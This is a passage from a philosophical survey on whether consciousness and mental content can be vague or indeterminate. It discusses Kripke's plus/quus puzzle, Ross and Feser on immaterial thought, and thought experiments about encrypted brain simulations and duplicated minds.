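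Tye admits that it can be vague whether a state is poised. On Schwitzgebel's reading, it can therefore be vague whether an animal is conscious, and only consciousness\* is sharp. The book's reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* instead takes Tye to hold that there is always a definite answer about whether consciousness\* has passed to the whole animal. The reviewer objects that it would then be arbitrary for one borderline arrangement to receive it while a very similar one didn't, and that Tye makes this same complaint against physicalists. On either reading, attributing sharp consciousness\* to particles does little to resolve the case of the snail.

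The reviewer thinks Tye should have accepted that consciousness is vague, and suggests why borderline cases are hard to imagine. According to Thomas Nagel, we imagine an experience from the inside by putting ourselves in a state that resembles it. Someone who imagined a borderline experience this way would be in a state that was itself only borderline conscious, and would hardly notice having succeeded. Imagining a borderline case from the outside is easy if consciousness is a poised state, since we can picture a state that is barely poised. Tye would say that our concept of consciousness doesn't allow borderline cases. The reviewer compares this concept to the old idea that living things contain a vital force, which left no room for borderline cases of life. People gave up that idea and now count viruses as borderline. Tye replies that life without a vital force makes sense, but that a similar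 change in our concept of consciousness would mean that nobody had ever felt anything. But the reviewer suggests only that we have wrongly associated feeling with something non-physical. This fits well with Perkins's claim that physicalism can allow borderline consciousness but strong versions of dualism can't.

### Papineau and the word "conscious"

David Papineau thinks that "conscious" is indeterminate in another way. In ordinary people, a certain type of brain tissue and a certain functional organisation always occur together. Our word could refer to either, and nothing in how we use it settles which. Papineau compares this to an Inuit word for whale oil when a petroleum product that looked and worked the same way came into use. If the word meant anything with that look and use, it applied to the new product, but if it meant a biological or chemical kind, it didn't. There may be no answer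 to whether it applied, even though there is no gradual series from one oil to the other.

On this view, a man with a toothache is determinately conscious, because he has both properties. A silicon copy of him has the organisation without the tissue, so nothing settles whether "conscious" applies to it. Yet Papineau also writes, in a passage Schwitzgebel quotes, "It is not vague how it is for the doppelgänger himself." He seems to place the indeterminacy in our word, not in how it is for the copy. It is hard to maintain both claims if the word is supposed to pick out exactly whether there is any way it is for the copy. Schwitzgebel doubts that the word is indeterminate in this way, because he thinks pains, sights and passing thoughts share one obvious property and that "conscious" refers to it.

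Brown and Papineau, in *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter*, extend the idea to a dispute among physicalists. Illusionists say that conscious states would have to be non-physical, so none exist. Other physicalists say that conscious states exist and are physical. Brown and Papineau think that past usage doesn't settle whether being non-physical is part of the meaning of "conscious". They compare the word to "caloric", the name for a fluid once thought to carry heat, and "star". When scientists found that there was no such fluid, they said that caloric didn't exist. When astronomers found that stars aren't fixed to celestial spheres, they said that stars weren't what people had thought. Brown and Papineau argue that both groups could equally well have chosen the other way.

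If they are right and physicalism is true, supervaluation implies that even the clearest case of consciousness isn't determinate. "The man with the toothache is conscious" is true on one way of making "conscious" exact and false on the other, so it isn't determinately true. But the two sides agree about everything in the man's brain and disagree only about how to make the word exact, so he could fairly say that his tooth hurts whichever way they choose.

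### What unsettled interpretation threatens

Suppose that experience depends on interpretation and that a system has two acceptable interpretations. Supervaluation then treats three cases differently: faint experience, vagueness about what kind of experience there is, and vagueness about whether there is any experience.

| Case | First interpretation ascribes | Second interpretation ascribes | What is settled |
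|---|---|---|---|
| A man hears a distant hum | A faint hum | A faint hum | That he has an experience, and which one |
| A man feels a light scratch | Pain | A tickle | That he has an experience, but not which one |
| A snail touches salt | A sting | Nothing | Neither |

Unsettled interpretation makes it indeterminate whether someone has any experience, however faint, only if some acceptable interpretations ascribe none, which is unlikely for a waking adult. Vague boundaries alone don't make it indeterminate. Weatherson once argued that consciousness must be vague because Chalmers is determinately conscious even though "David Chalmers" is a vague name, with many overlapping candidates for what it refers to. Simon replies that Chalmers can be determinately conscious without consciousness being vague, as long as every candidate is conscious.

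For ordinary adults, indeterminacy about which mental states they have is a more serious threat than indeterminacy about whether they have a mind. Brown and Jones disagree about Ella, who clearly has a mind. Simon's argument, even if it succeeds, does not rule out indeterminacy about which mental states someone has. It would rule out the snail case if vague standards of interpretation produced it, and by Antony's conditional the usual functionalist theories would then be false as they stand. But it would not rule out the scratch case, since Simon accepts that it can be vague whether a sensation is a pain or a tickle.

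How much a functionalist loses by accepting this depends on how far apart the acceptable interpretations are. The man with the toothache winces, complains and rings the dentist, so an interpretation on which he is enjoying himself would need as many excuses as the story about the chocolates. The acceptable interpretations therefore agree that he is in pain. They may not agree on the exact quality of the ache. Porter would object, but the man's own reports are too coarse to show that the quality is exact. The acceptable interpretations also agree that the woman with the restaurant bill is thinking about numbers. But if Dennett is right, there may be no fact about whether she believes that the waiter has made a mistake or that he has cheated her, provided both interpretations predict her behaviour equally well.

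## Denying that minds depend on interpretation

Anyone who settles for what all acceptable interpretations share must assume that they share enough. It may be indeterminate whether the woman with the restaurant bill thinks the waiter cheated her, as long as she is adding on every acceptable interpretation. James Ross thought that the physical facts don't determine even that she is adding. Since he was sure that people do add, he concluded that their adding isn't wholly physical, and so can't consist in a good interpretation of a physical system. Philosophers who respond this way accept that minds are determinate and keep the determinacy principle, but reject the claim that minds depend on which interpretation is correct.

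### Plus and quus

Ross's main example comes from Saul Kripke's book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose the woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that, given what she has always meant by "plus", she should have said 5. In the past, he claims, she meant a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

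*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 57 and 1 | 58 | 5 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Every answer she has ever given fits both functions. If she has paid larger bills, the sceptic can replace 57 with a number larger than any she has added, and there is always such a number, as Feser (2013) points out in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*. If she once told herself "I mean plus, not quus", he will ask what she meant by "plus" on that occasion. He can ask the same about any picture or feeling that passed through her mind.

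The sceptic thinks that even an omniscient God who surveyed her whole past would find nothing that made her mean plus rather than quus, so her memory is not at issue. Kripke raises the same question about machines. Whether a machine that outputs 5 has broken down depends on which function it is supposed to compute, since a quus machine that outputs 5 is working perfectly. The builder could say which function that is, but then the sceptic will ask what the builder meant.

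### Ross's argument

Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, thinks the sceptic is right about machines and wrong about people. His argument runs:

1. Formal thinking, such as adding or reasoning by a rule of logic, is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate between rival functions.
3. So no formal thinking is a wholly physical process.

Thinking is determinate in Ross's sense if it has one definite form and excludes every incompatible form. This sense of "determinate" is unrelated to determinism in physics.

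To show that people do think this way, Ross considers modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if *p* then *q*" and "*p*" to "*q*". Reasoning by this rule is valid because it can never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, whatever *p* and *q* are. Ross points out that this is already true of a single inference, the first time someone makes it. Another rule could match modus ponens for sentences of under a million words but permit any conclusion from longer ones. If nothing settled which of the two rules someone was following, nothing would settle whether her present inference was valid. Similarly, a person who adds 11 and 11 is doing something that would have given 44 if she had been adding 22 and 22 and made no mistakes. Some sums are too long for her to finish, but Ross treats this as a limit on her, not on what she is doing. He compares it to his own inability to do modus ponens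 in Portuguese.

Ross argues that machines are different because two incompatible functions always fit a machine's outputs equally well. The difference might appear only after the machine has worn out, or only in what it would have done with other inputs. Even an infinite run wouldn't settle which function it computes, since two functions can agree on all the even numbers and differ on odd ones. Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about whether the machine adds, but Ross concludes that it doesn't add. He reasons that a process that counts as addition has to be addition and not something incompatible with it, so a process that is no more addition than quaddition is neither. As he puts it, "the machine adds the way puppets walk." This goes further than supervaluation, which makes it indeterminate, rather than false, that the gate computes AND.

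Ross can reach his conclusion with Leibniz's law alone if the physicalist identifies adding with a physical process. But many physicalists say only that physical facts ground adding. Against them, Ross needs something like the determinacy principle. He relies on it when he argues that a single case of adding settles the right answer for every other case, and that nothing physical could do this.

Ross doesn't deny that people need brains to think. Feser explains that, in the Aristotelian tradition to which Ross belongs, brain activity is normally necessary for thought but never sufficient, and a brain injury hinders thinking much as smudging a sentence hinders it from conveying its meaning. The same tradition treats pains and other sensations as bodily, so the argument applies to adding up a restaurant bill but not to having a toothache. Ross tries to extend it from logic and arithmetic to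 all thinking, arguing that nobody can be halfway between asserting one thing and asserting another, though he admits that this is harder to make convincing. If he were right, there would be a fact about what Ella believed, however well Brown's and Jones's interpretations both worked.

### Whether people only simulate adding

A physicalist can agree with Ross about machines and say the same about people. On this view nobody really adds or does modus ponens, but people come close enough for every practical purpose. Ross objects that this leaves no room for logic or mathematics. Feser adds that the view is self-defeating for two reasons. Any argument for it would have to be valid, but the view implies that no argument anyone gives is determinately valid. Also, someone has to know exactly what adding is to deny that people do it.

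The philosopher Peter Dillard tried to answer these charges in 2014, and Feser (2017) responds to him in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*. Dillard says that whether one sentence of a formal language follows from others has nothing to do with human thinking. Feser replies that even if this is so, Ross is asking whether anyone's thinking could conform to logic. Dillard also borrows an idea from Quine, that people count as meaning the same as we do so long as they don't give our remarks blank stares. But a stare is as open to interpretation as a word. And as Feser says, beginners stare at the valid argument "Either 2 + 2 = 5 or the sky is blue; 2 + 2 isn't 5; so the sky is blue" and nod at the invalid argument "If it's raining, the streets are wet; the streets are wet; so it's raining".

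Feser is right that using a word without drawing stares is a poor substitute for meaning something by it. His charge that denying determinate meaning is self-defeating is less secure. Davidson's speaker can truly say "By 'Rome' I mean Rome" on every acceptable interpretation, because each one gives the name the same reference in both places. If each interpretation also reinterprets "plus", "add" and "sum" to match one another, then "I can add" is true on every interpretation too, and someone who thinks that meaning is indeterminate doesn't have to say that nobody adds. Validity is harder for her, because on some of the interpretations that make "my argument is valid" true, her word "valid" doesn't mean valid. She then has to explain why her conclusions deserve belief.

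### No fact, or not enough evidence

In *Against Physicalism* (2013), the physicist Robert Oerter argues that Ross has shown only that we can't tell which function a machine computes. One can draw infinitely many curves through any finite set of points, but it doesn't follow that no particular curve produced them. Colin McGinn similarly holds that the native's word "gavagai" has a definite meaning that outsiders can't discover. A blog post supporting Oerter, *More on the Ross/Feser argument* (2013), objects that Ross never considers looking inside the calculator to see how it works.

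Ross claims that the indeterminacy remains however minutely one describes the machine's "innermost mechanisms", but looking inside makes more difference than he allows. Suppose a calculator has circuits that add digits and carry, and no part that responds to whether a number has reached 57. Chance events aside, its physical state and the laws of nature then fix what it would display for any pair of numbers that anyone could type in, even if nobody has yet typed 68 and 57. If two functions differ within the calculator's range, its construction determines which of them its outputs would match.

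A calculator's construction doesn't fully settle what it is computing. Suppose it has room for only six digits and drops any further to the left. When someone enters 600,000 + 500,000, it displays 100,000. One engineer says that it is adding but has run out of room. Another says that it is correctly computing addition modulo a million, which is ordinary addition with every whole million dropped from the result, just as a clock drops every full twelve hours.

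| Calculation | Display | Judged as addition | Judged as addition modulo a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 + 300,000 | 500,000 | Right | Right |
| 600,000 + 500,000 | 100,000 | Wrong | Right |

The engineers agree about every part of the calculator and everything it would ever display. They disagree about what it ought to display, so more data about the calculator alone wouldn't help them. Oerter's objection therefore works against Ross's examples of outputs that diverge in the distant future, but it doesn't answer Kripke's question about breakdowns.

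Feser mostly relies on that question. Dillard also objected to Ross in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011), arguing in part, as Feser reports it, that there is a determinate difference between an AND gate and an OR gate. Feser answered that one can't tell from physics alone whether a circuit is a working AND gate or a malfunctioning gate of another kind. He could have given a stronger answer, since even a gate that works perfectly computes AND on one labelling of its voltages and OR on the other.

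A physicalist might look for the missing standard in the history or surroundings of the machine or brain. Brian Leftow makes a suggestion of this kind about the content of thought. Feser replies that one could include the whole physical universe and still ask whether the next output was a malfunction. He adds that causal links to the environment can't distinguish the thought of a triangle from the thought of a trilateral, because everything with three angles also has three sides. He also borrows Hilary Putnam's example of a dog whose brain has evolved to get it meat. The dog is equally satisfied with a vegetable protein that looks, smells and tastes the same, so its evolution gives us no reason to say that its brain state represents meat in particular.

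These examples show how hard it is for causes to fix fine distinctions in content, but they don't undermine Lewis's preference for natural interpretations, which he offered as an answer to Kripke. Quus treats numbers above and below 57 differently for no reason, so a preference for naturalness easily excludes it. That preference is less useful for the calculator, because addition modulo a million is nearly as orderly as addition. But Ross needs to show that nothing in the physical world could ever fix a standard, and his examples don't establish that.

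### Hilda and the calculator

Oerter also accuses Ross of inconsistency. He imagines a woman called Hilda who can add, and says that if Ross's reasoning shows that a computer can't add, it also shows that Hilda can't. In a 2013 post, *Can machines beg the question?*, Feser replies that the reasoning applies to Hilda only if we assume she is purely physical. Both sides accept that the computer is purely physical, but they disagree about whether Hilda is. Ross concludes that she isn't, since she does add, and Feser is right that this is consistent.

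Ross still has a problem with Hilda, because Kripke's question also applies to her. She has a finite brain, makes mistakes and will die before she has added most numbers. Ross sets these limits aside as external to what she is doing. The engineer makes the same allowance for the calculator by saying that it is adding but has run out of room. Ross therefore has to find a fact about Hilda that justifies the allowance for her and has no counterpart in the calculator.

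Feser answers that to mean addition is to be in a state of its own kind, which nobody can explain in terms of behaviour, images or anything else. A written word has a shape as well as a meaning, so one can ask how that shape came to have that meaning. He thinks a concept has no nature except to be about what it is about, so the sceptic cannot ask the same question about a concept. Kripke had considered an answer like this and found it desperate, because it leaves the state completely mysterious. Feser replies that accepting a mystery is better than denying that we mean addition, which he considers incoherent.

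But if we allow unexplained states of meaning, a physicalist can claim them too. Dillard compares mitosis, the ordinary division of a cell's nucleus, with an invented process called "schmitosis", which matches mitosis for the first 10*n* divisions and then produces an entirely different set of chromosomes. He argues that the lower-level physical facts don't settle which of the two a cell is undergoing, even though mitosis is a physical process. Perhaps the state of meaning addition is also physical but doesn't reduce to anything simpler. Feser objects that the comparison fails because cell division has no meaning.

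That is a real difference, but it doesn't explain why an irreducible state that has a meaning must be immaterial. Feser believes that water, trees and dogs are material even though they have powers that don't reduce to those of their parts. So he can't argue that whatever the lower-level physics doesn't determine is immaterial. He has to rely on the claim that matter can only approximate a pure function, as Ross says a door only approximates a perfect rectangle. This comparison is doubtful for digital machines, because a calculator can display exactly the right answer to 2 + 2, while no door has perfectly straight edges.

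### What introspection supplies

John Searle also thought that each of us can tell what we mean, but he drew no conclusion about immaterial minds. In *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person* (1987), he argues that Quine's conclusion is plainly false in one's own case. When Searle says "rabbit", he knows that he means a rabbit and not an undetached rabbit part. Quine's example depends on readers grasping that difference. Searle infers that Quine was wrong to assume that only behaviour counts as evidence of meaning.

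Kripke's puzzle is harder to answer this way, because his sceptic accepts whatever introspection reveals as evidence. An image can fit several thoughts. Feser uses Descartes's example of a polygon with a thousand sides, which looks the same in imagination as one with 1,002 sides, although the thoughts are different. He takes this to show that thoughts aren't images. It also means that someone who appeals to introspection has to find more in it than words, images and feelings.

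Terence Horgan and George Graham argue in *Phenomenal Intentionality and Content Determinacy* (2012) that thinking has a phenomenal character of its own, which makes the content of a thought determinate. On their view, what it is like to think of a rabbit differs from what it is like to think of rabbit parts, even if the thinker says and pictures the same things. A thought would then have definite content before anyone interpreted it, and an interpreter could be right or wrong about that content. But many philosophers who attend to their own thinking find no such character. Even if it exists, it would have to distinguish plus from quus for numbers that the thinker will never consider, and it is hard to see how the character of a brief experience could do that.

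In *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?* (2013), Adam Pautz argues against giving the feel of thinking this role, but he gives sensory experience a different one. Lewis's principle of charity relies on Karl's evidence, and Pautz complains that Lewis had no account of what determines that evidence. Pautz proposes that Karl's sensory experiences determine it. On his view, these experiences have their content independently of interpretation, and Karl's beliefs are those that make the best sense of him given the experiences. For instance, if Karl sees and tastes wine, an interpretation on which he has every reason to think he is drinking tea is a bad one.

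Pautz's proposal only partly frees the mind from interpretation, because the last step from experience to belief still depends on it. Brown and Jones could agree about everything Ella had ever seen and felt and still disagree about what she believed. The proposal therefore protects the toothache from interpretation better than it protects thoughts about the restaurant bill. Ross's argument protects only the thoughts about the bill.

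### The mapmaker

In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Alexander Lerchner argues that computation can't produce consciousness because every computation presupposes a conscious agent. Physical processes are continuous, while a computation has a limited number of distinct symbols, so he says somebody has to divide the physical process into states and decide what each one stands for. He calls this agent a mapmaker and argues that it must already have experiences. He doesn't rule out conscious artificial systems, but he thinks their physical constitution would have to make them conscious, not their programs.

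The main reply, from Ma and Kanai, is that a circuit's organisation doesn't depend on labels. For example, nobody has to decide that high voltages go together. If a gate receives 4.7 volts instead of 5, the next gate responds the same way, whether or not anyone is watching. So circuits already sort continuous voltages into a few kinds. Lerchner's argument works against a theory that makes experience depend on what the symbols stand for, but a functionalist can base experience on the sorting instead.

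### Robinson's regress

Howard Robinson also argues that interpretation presupposes a mind, and he thinks this leads to dualism. He first argues against Dennett that if a thing has thoughts only because something interprets it as having them, the interpreter must have thoughts too, and would need an interpreter of its own, and so on. In *Robinson's Regress Argument from Vagueness to Dualism* (2020), Dean Zimmerman allows that this regress may be a serious problem for Dennett as Robinson reads him. It isn't a problem for Lewis, because on his view an interpretation only has to fit Karl, and nobody has to carry it out.

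Robinson then extends the regress from thoughts to the things that think. Zimmerman sets out the argument from Robinson's book *From the Knowledge Argument to Mental Substance* (2016) in roughly these steps:

1. Brains, human bodies and all similar objects are vague.
2. Vague objects exist only if there are minds with concepts of them.
3. So if we were brains or bodies, our own existence would depend on those concepts.
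4. But a mind that supplies the concepts can't itself depend on them, because that would start a regress.
5. So we aren't brains or bodies.

Robinson defends the second step by saying that to call some grains a heap is to say that someone can properly see them as a heap. This helps him with the sorites paradox, because as the grains disappear one by one, a person may at some point stop being inclined to say "heap". Zimmerman replies that "could be seen as a heap, if anyone were there to see it" would help just as much without implying that heaps depend on minds. Suppose all life on Earth had ended 700 million years ago and no minds had ever evolved elsewhere. There would still have been organisms before that, and continents would still have drifted, even though nobody would ever have had the concepts needed to describe them.

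Zimmerman also doubts the regress. He uses an essay by Jorge Luis Borges, who suggests that some passages written before Kafka are Kafkaesque only because Kafka later wrote his own books. Kafka's writing thus produced both his novels and the quality of being Kafkaesque, which the novels have. In the same way, the physical activity in a head could be the basis for both a brain's existence and its having the concept of a brain, so the brain wouldn't have to think about itself in order to exist.

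In conversation with Zimmerman, Robinson replied that no physical description guarantees that there is a thinker who has any concepts. Zimmerman, also a dualist, is inclined to agree but isn't sure that this saves the regress argument. If it does, the argument depends mainly on Robinson's other objections to physicalism, since a physicalist who rejects those can explain the brain and its concepts together.

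### Where the line moves

Goff uses property dualism to argue that consciousness is precise. On the linguistic theory of vagueness, "tall" is vague because speakers have never chosen between many slightly different properties, such as being over 178 centimetres and being over 179. "Conscious" would be vague in this way only if there were several properties it might stand for. But a property dualist thinks it stands for a single property, distinct from all the physical ones, so everything either has it or lacks it. This seems to require implausibly exact laws, which Goff avoids by holding that consciousness is present throughout nature. A dualist could instead accept vagueness in the world itself, but would then have to give up the claim that consciousness is precise.

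Panpsychism removes the line between matter that has experience and matter that has none, but Schwitzgebel points out that one can still ask which groups of particles are conscious. Even if each particle in a head has some experience, it doesn't follow that the head has one experience of its own. The obvious way to distinguish a brain from a brain plus a nearby chair is by how the particles are organised, but organisation is vague.

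Dualists who believe in souls have a related problem. A soul isn't vague, but the body it belongs to develops gradually. The law that attaches souls to bodies needs either an exact threshold, as arbitrary as 0.6134, or vague conditions, which would make it vague whether some bodies have souls. Zimmerman mentions one physical alternative, which Roderick Chisholm and Philip Quinn took fairly seriously, where each person is a single tiny particle somewhere in the brain. This would be exact enough for Porter, but nothing known about brains suggests that any particle in them is special.

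Ross and Feser draw their line at concepts. Feser thinks a dog has pains and desires but no beliefs in the sense that people have them, because it can't form concepts. But children learn arithmetic gradually. A girl who can count blocks at four may manage small sums at five and carry digits at seven. If adding is all or nothing, as Ross holds, there was a first moment when she could add. He admits that correct answers don't always reveal when someone has acquired the ability, so he can say the moment was exact and her teacher couldn't have noticed it. The moment would be a real change in the girl, so unlike the exact boundary of "bald", it wouldn't depend on how people use a word. But he would still have to explain why the change came on one day and not the day before, when her brain and her answers were almost the same.

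## Test cases on which the positions differ

Two thought experiments about computers are better test cases for the five answers than snails or small children, because we can stipulate every physical fact about the computers, while nobody knows in enough detail what goes on inside a snail or a small child. In one, a computer runs a mind under an interpretation that nobody could find in practice. In the other, the interpretation is easy to find, but it is unclear whether the computer fits it once, twice or not at all. In both, we assume that a computer running the right program would have experiences.

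### A mind under encryption

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting them. Stoica used it to argue that a server could have many minds. Wegloop and Vach describe a toy version in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*. The key is a secret prime number. To encrypt a 0 or a 1, one adds a multiple of the key, and to decrypt the result, one divides by the key and keeps the remainder. With a key of 5, 10 can stand for 0 and 16 for 1. Someone who doesn't know the key can still multiply 10 by 16 to get 160, which leaves a remainder of 0, the right answer to 0 AND 1. Addition, subtraction and multiplication are enough to build the other logic gates, so the method works for any program. This toy version would be easy to break, but cryptographers generally believe that serious versions could resist even quantum computers.

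The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, asks whether a computer would be "silently producing your consciousness" if it ran a simulation of your brain encrypted this way and the only key were hidden in another galaxy. To everyone in our galaxy, the computer would seem to be shuffling random digits. Aaronson credits the case to his former student Andy Drucker.

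Jessica Taylor, who posts as jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, credits it to Aaronson and builds a longer argument on it. She is mainly interested in what minds believe, and she assumes that the physical facts fix the mental ones. She then moves the key away in three stages:

1. The key is nearby. A company uses brain simulations as workers. It encrypts them, runs them and decrypts the finished work, which might include papers about consciousness. Taylor doubts that encryption could give the company all this work without anyone experiencing anything.
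2. The key is far away. Someone moves it one centimetre at a time until it is a light year from the computer. If this ended the worker's experience, either one particular centimetre would make the difference or the experience would fade with distance, though nothing the worker did would change.
3. The key no longer exists. If destroying it a light year away changed the worker's behaviour at once, the effect would have travelled faster than light. If it ended her experience without changing her behaviour, she would become a kind of zombie. She might even have to wake up again if somebody later guessed the key.

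Anyone who accepts that the worker is conscious while the key is nearby has little reason to change that view as the key moves away. Moving the key produces a sorites series, but it changes nothing that a functionalist considers relevant to her mind, so there is no reason to expect borderline cases of consciousness.

The argument is easier to resist at the start, perhaps by saying that nobody experiences anything until someone decrypts the result. Jason Resch's mailing-list post *Fully Homomorphic Encryption* describes a case that makes this hard to believe. He gives someone his encrypted brain state, and they compute a year of its activity and send back the result, which he decrypts to get a brain state that has developed for a year. Decryption only translates the final state, so the year is unlikely to have taken place then.

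By the end of Taylor's argument, the physical facts fix what the worker believes, but nobody could work it out from them in a reasonable time. The worker herself knows what she believes, and she might even know the key. Taylor thinks there are three possible conclusions:

- Mind exceeds reality. Even someone who knew everything real, and could use all of reality's computing power, couldn't efficiently work out what the worker believes.
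- Reality has more computing power than physics. Our universe might be a simulation, for instance, running on something more powerful than a quantum computer.
- Reality contains more information than physics. High-level patterns, including minds, might be real in their own right and not just summaries of what particles do.

Of the three claims, she finds it least intuitive that mind exceeds reality, and she tentatively accepts that one of the other two is true. Either would make strict physicalism false.

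In the comments on Taylor's post, one reader objected that the physical state of the air and light fixes how a rainbow looks, even if nobody could calculate its appearance from the particles, and that we don't conclude from this that the appearance goes beyond physics. Taylor replied that the rainbow calculation may not be hard in the way that breaking a code is, and that if it is, rainbows raise the same puzzle. When asked why efficiency matters so much, she said that if we see the answer to a hard computation, we assume the computation happened somewhere. She thinks some process must produce experience too, and that it should be reasonably efficient.

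But the encrypted computer already performs all the computation that the worker's thoughts require, and only an outsider who wants a translation has to break the code. As another commenter pointed out, a brain has its own computing power, so adding more computation to make its experiences real seems unnecessary.

Aaronson makes the same point in *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption*, using an example from Daniel Gottesman. Alice has some encrypted emails and a public key, which lets her encrypt things but not decrypt them. She uploads her brain to a computer, encrypts the upload with the same key and reads the emails from inside. As far as anyone knows, she couldn't bring their contents back out without a hopelessly long computation. Yet the computer has only done ordinary computing. Taylor's argument therefore shows that outsiders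 may be unable to work out a mind from the physical facts, but physicalism doesn't imply that they could do so quickly.

### Whether a hidden interpretation can be correct

Adele Lopez, another commenter on Taylor's post, suggested setting consciousness aside and considering a simulated robot that uses sensors to learn about its surroundings. Many mappings from physical states to the robot's sensory states would satisfy Taylor's conditions. Some are so contrived that the robot's knowledge would exceed reality, but Lopez thinks we can ignore these because they are too complex.

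Complexity is a good reason to ignore contrived mappings, but it doesn't clearly exclude the mapping that reveals the worker. A decryption program is short, and it runs quickly once it has the key. If we rank interpretations only by the length of the shortest program, the program doesn't need to contain the key. It could try every key until the result made sense. The search might take longer than the age of the universe, but the program would need only a few lines of code.

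Someone could also penalise slow programs. While the key exists, a fast program can look it up in the physical world, but after the key is destroyed, a fast program has to contain it. If each extra bit halves an interpretation's weight, a 256-bit key could reduce the weight by a factor of about 10⁷⁷. The worker would then count for almost nothing because of an event a light year away. Taylor's argument about distance is a good reason not to measure minds this way.

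In reply to Lopez, Taylor allowed that it might be indeterminate which mapping is correct, and suggested that the facts about minds might then be a disjunction over a class of equally good mappings. This works if every mapping in the class ascribes the same beliefs to the worker, since supervaluation then makes the worker's beliefs determinate. If the mappings ascribe different beliefs, the disjunction doesn't describe anyone's state of mind. Even when the mappings agree, they all still depend on the key, so the worker's beliefs are no easier to compute.

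Vanessa Kosoy argues in a comment on Aaronson's later post that Alice would experience nothing inside the encryption unless she knew how to decrypt it. On Kosoy's theory, the universe runs a program only if physical history would have been different had the program's outputs been different. What would have been different depends on Alice's own model of the world. Without the decryption key, she can't predict how her choices inside the encryption would affect the computer, whose states look random to her. Kosoy calls this an informal sketch. It gives a principled reason to reject hidden interpretations, but it oddly implies that whether Alice has any experiences after uploading herself could depend on whether she was told the key beforehand.

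For both Lewis and Dennett, an interpretation can be correct even if nobody has found it. An interpretation that nobody could find can therefore be correct too, unless correctness depends partly on how useful the interpretation is to interpreters, as it does when Tomasik dismisses joke interpretations.

The worker's interpretation also meets most of the constraints on implementation. Each digit of the original program has its own encrypted number, and the gates would respond correctly to other inputs. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), a companion to Ma and Kanai's argument about labels, holds that calling something a simulation doesn't show that it lacks consciousness. A critic who accepts that consciousness depends on a system's own organisation has to say which part of that organisation is missing.

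Mallah's strict rule seems to exclude this encoding, because it forbids an encrypted result from carrying more information about the earlier digits than the digit it stands for. With the key 5, both 100 and 160 stand for 0. But if the program always starts with 10 for 0 and 16 for 1, then 100 must come from 0 AND 0, and 160 from 0 AND 1 or 1 AND 0. Mallah could allow the encoding by treating all numbers with the same remainder when divided by the key as one state, but only someone with the key would think of grouping them that way.

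### Two keys for one run

Wegloop and Vach use their toy version to argue that nobody can simulate a conscious experience. They show that one encrypted input can have two different decryptions, as these numbers do:

| Encrypted number | Decrypted with the key 3 | Decrypted with the key 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 × 16 = 160 | 1 AND 1 = 1 | 0 AND 1 = 0 |

Suppose someone encrypts the input to a simulated person. With one key, she is watching a video of somebody asking her name, and with the other, a video of a cat playing with yarn. If her experience depends only on what the computer does, it has to match both videos, which is impossible. If it also depends on how the input was made, nobody can tell which experience a randomly generated input would produce. Wegloop and Vach conclude that simulating a person doesn't reproduce her experience.

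They consider the reply that the run produces both experiences. They object that a shaking box of sand would then also produce all kinds of experiences, because some selection of its grains would happen to match a simulation. But the encrypted run differs from the sand because the computer really does carry out two computations at once, since multiplying two numbers also multiplies their remainders, whatever the numbers are. The sand matches a computation only after someone has searched for grains that fit. A defender of many minds can therefore accept two minds in this computer and none in the sand.

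The five answers differ over the worker whose key no longer exists:

| Answer | Verdict | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One interpretation is best | She has a mind, because no other reading fits nearly as well | Nobody could ever find out what she thinks, and a run with two keys produces a tie |
| Every good interpretation has its own mind | She has a mind, and a run with two keys has two | It is vague which readings are good enough |
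| Determinate facts can rest on vague ones | She has a mind if all acceptable standards count hidden readings, and is a borderline case if only some do | Her toothache may be a borderline case even though an unencrypted worker with the same toothache is a clear one |
| Facts about minds are less definite than they seem | There may be no fact about whether she has experiences | She would write the same papers about her experiences as a clearly conscious colleague |
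| Minds don't depend on interpretation | Her mind, if any, depends on the physical process or on further laws | She might complain of a toothache that she doesn't have |

Integrated information theory, which *Consciousness* (2014) defends, implies this last verdict. On this theory, a simulated brain, encrypted or not, lacks the real causal power that consciousness requires, just as a simulated star doesn't bend space around the computer.

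Aaronson explores another physical condition, that a conscious system has to keep amplifying microscopic fluctuations into lasting records that nobody can reverse. He doesn't claim that this is true. He suspects that an encrypted simulation couldn't meet the condition and stay properly encrypted, because the fluctuations wouldn't be encrypted and would leak information.

### One mind becoming two

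Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences, not one. If they had only one, copying a brain in agony would do no harm, and if the universe is infinite and already contains every possible human brain state, nobody could ever cause pain. Bostrom then asks when the second experience begins.

He imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a mind. Someone draws an imaginary line lengthwise through every wire, where no current crosses, then puts insulation along the line and moves the halves apart. Drawing the line changes nothing, and moving the halves apart only separates two computers that already work independently. So the second experience must begin when the insulation goes in, because before that, a blockage in one half of a wire would have diverted current into the other half.

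One can add the insulation gradually, component by component. Copying a single gate doesn't duplicate any experience, because the two copies feed into the same next step. Bostrom thinks that as the independent stretches get longer, fragments of a second experience appear, each when its stretch of circuit is large enough to have produced that fragment by itself.

Aaronson asks whether a computer would create three experiences if it simulated a brain three times and took a majority vote to correct errors. By Bostrom's test, it creates one experience if it votes after every gate, and three if it votes only once, at the end of a long run. There may be no definite answer for voting intervals in between.

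The insulation can instead start thin everywhere and gradually get thicker. Bostrom models thin insulation as a device that lets a signal through with some probability. Suppose the insulation is very leaky, but by luck no signal crosses it during the run. The halves then do exactly what two separate computers would have done. If running a computation requires reliability, and reliability comes in degrees, then duplication seems to come in degrees too.

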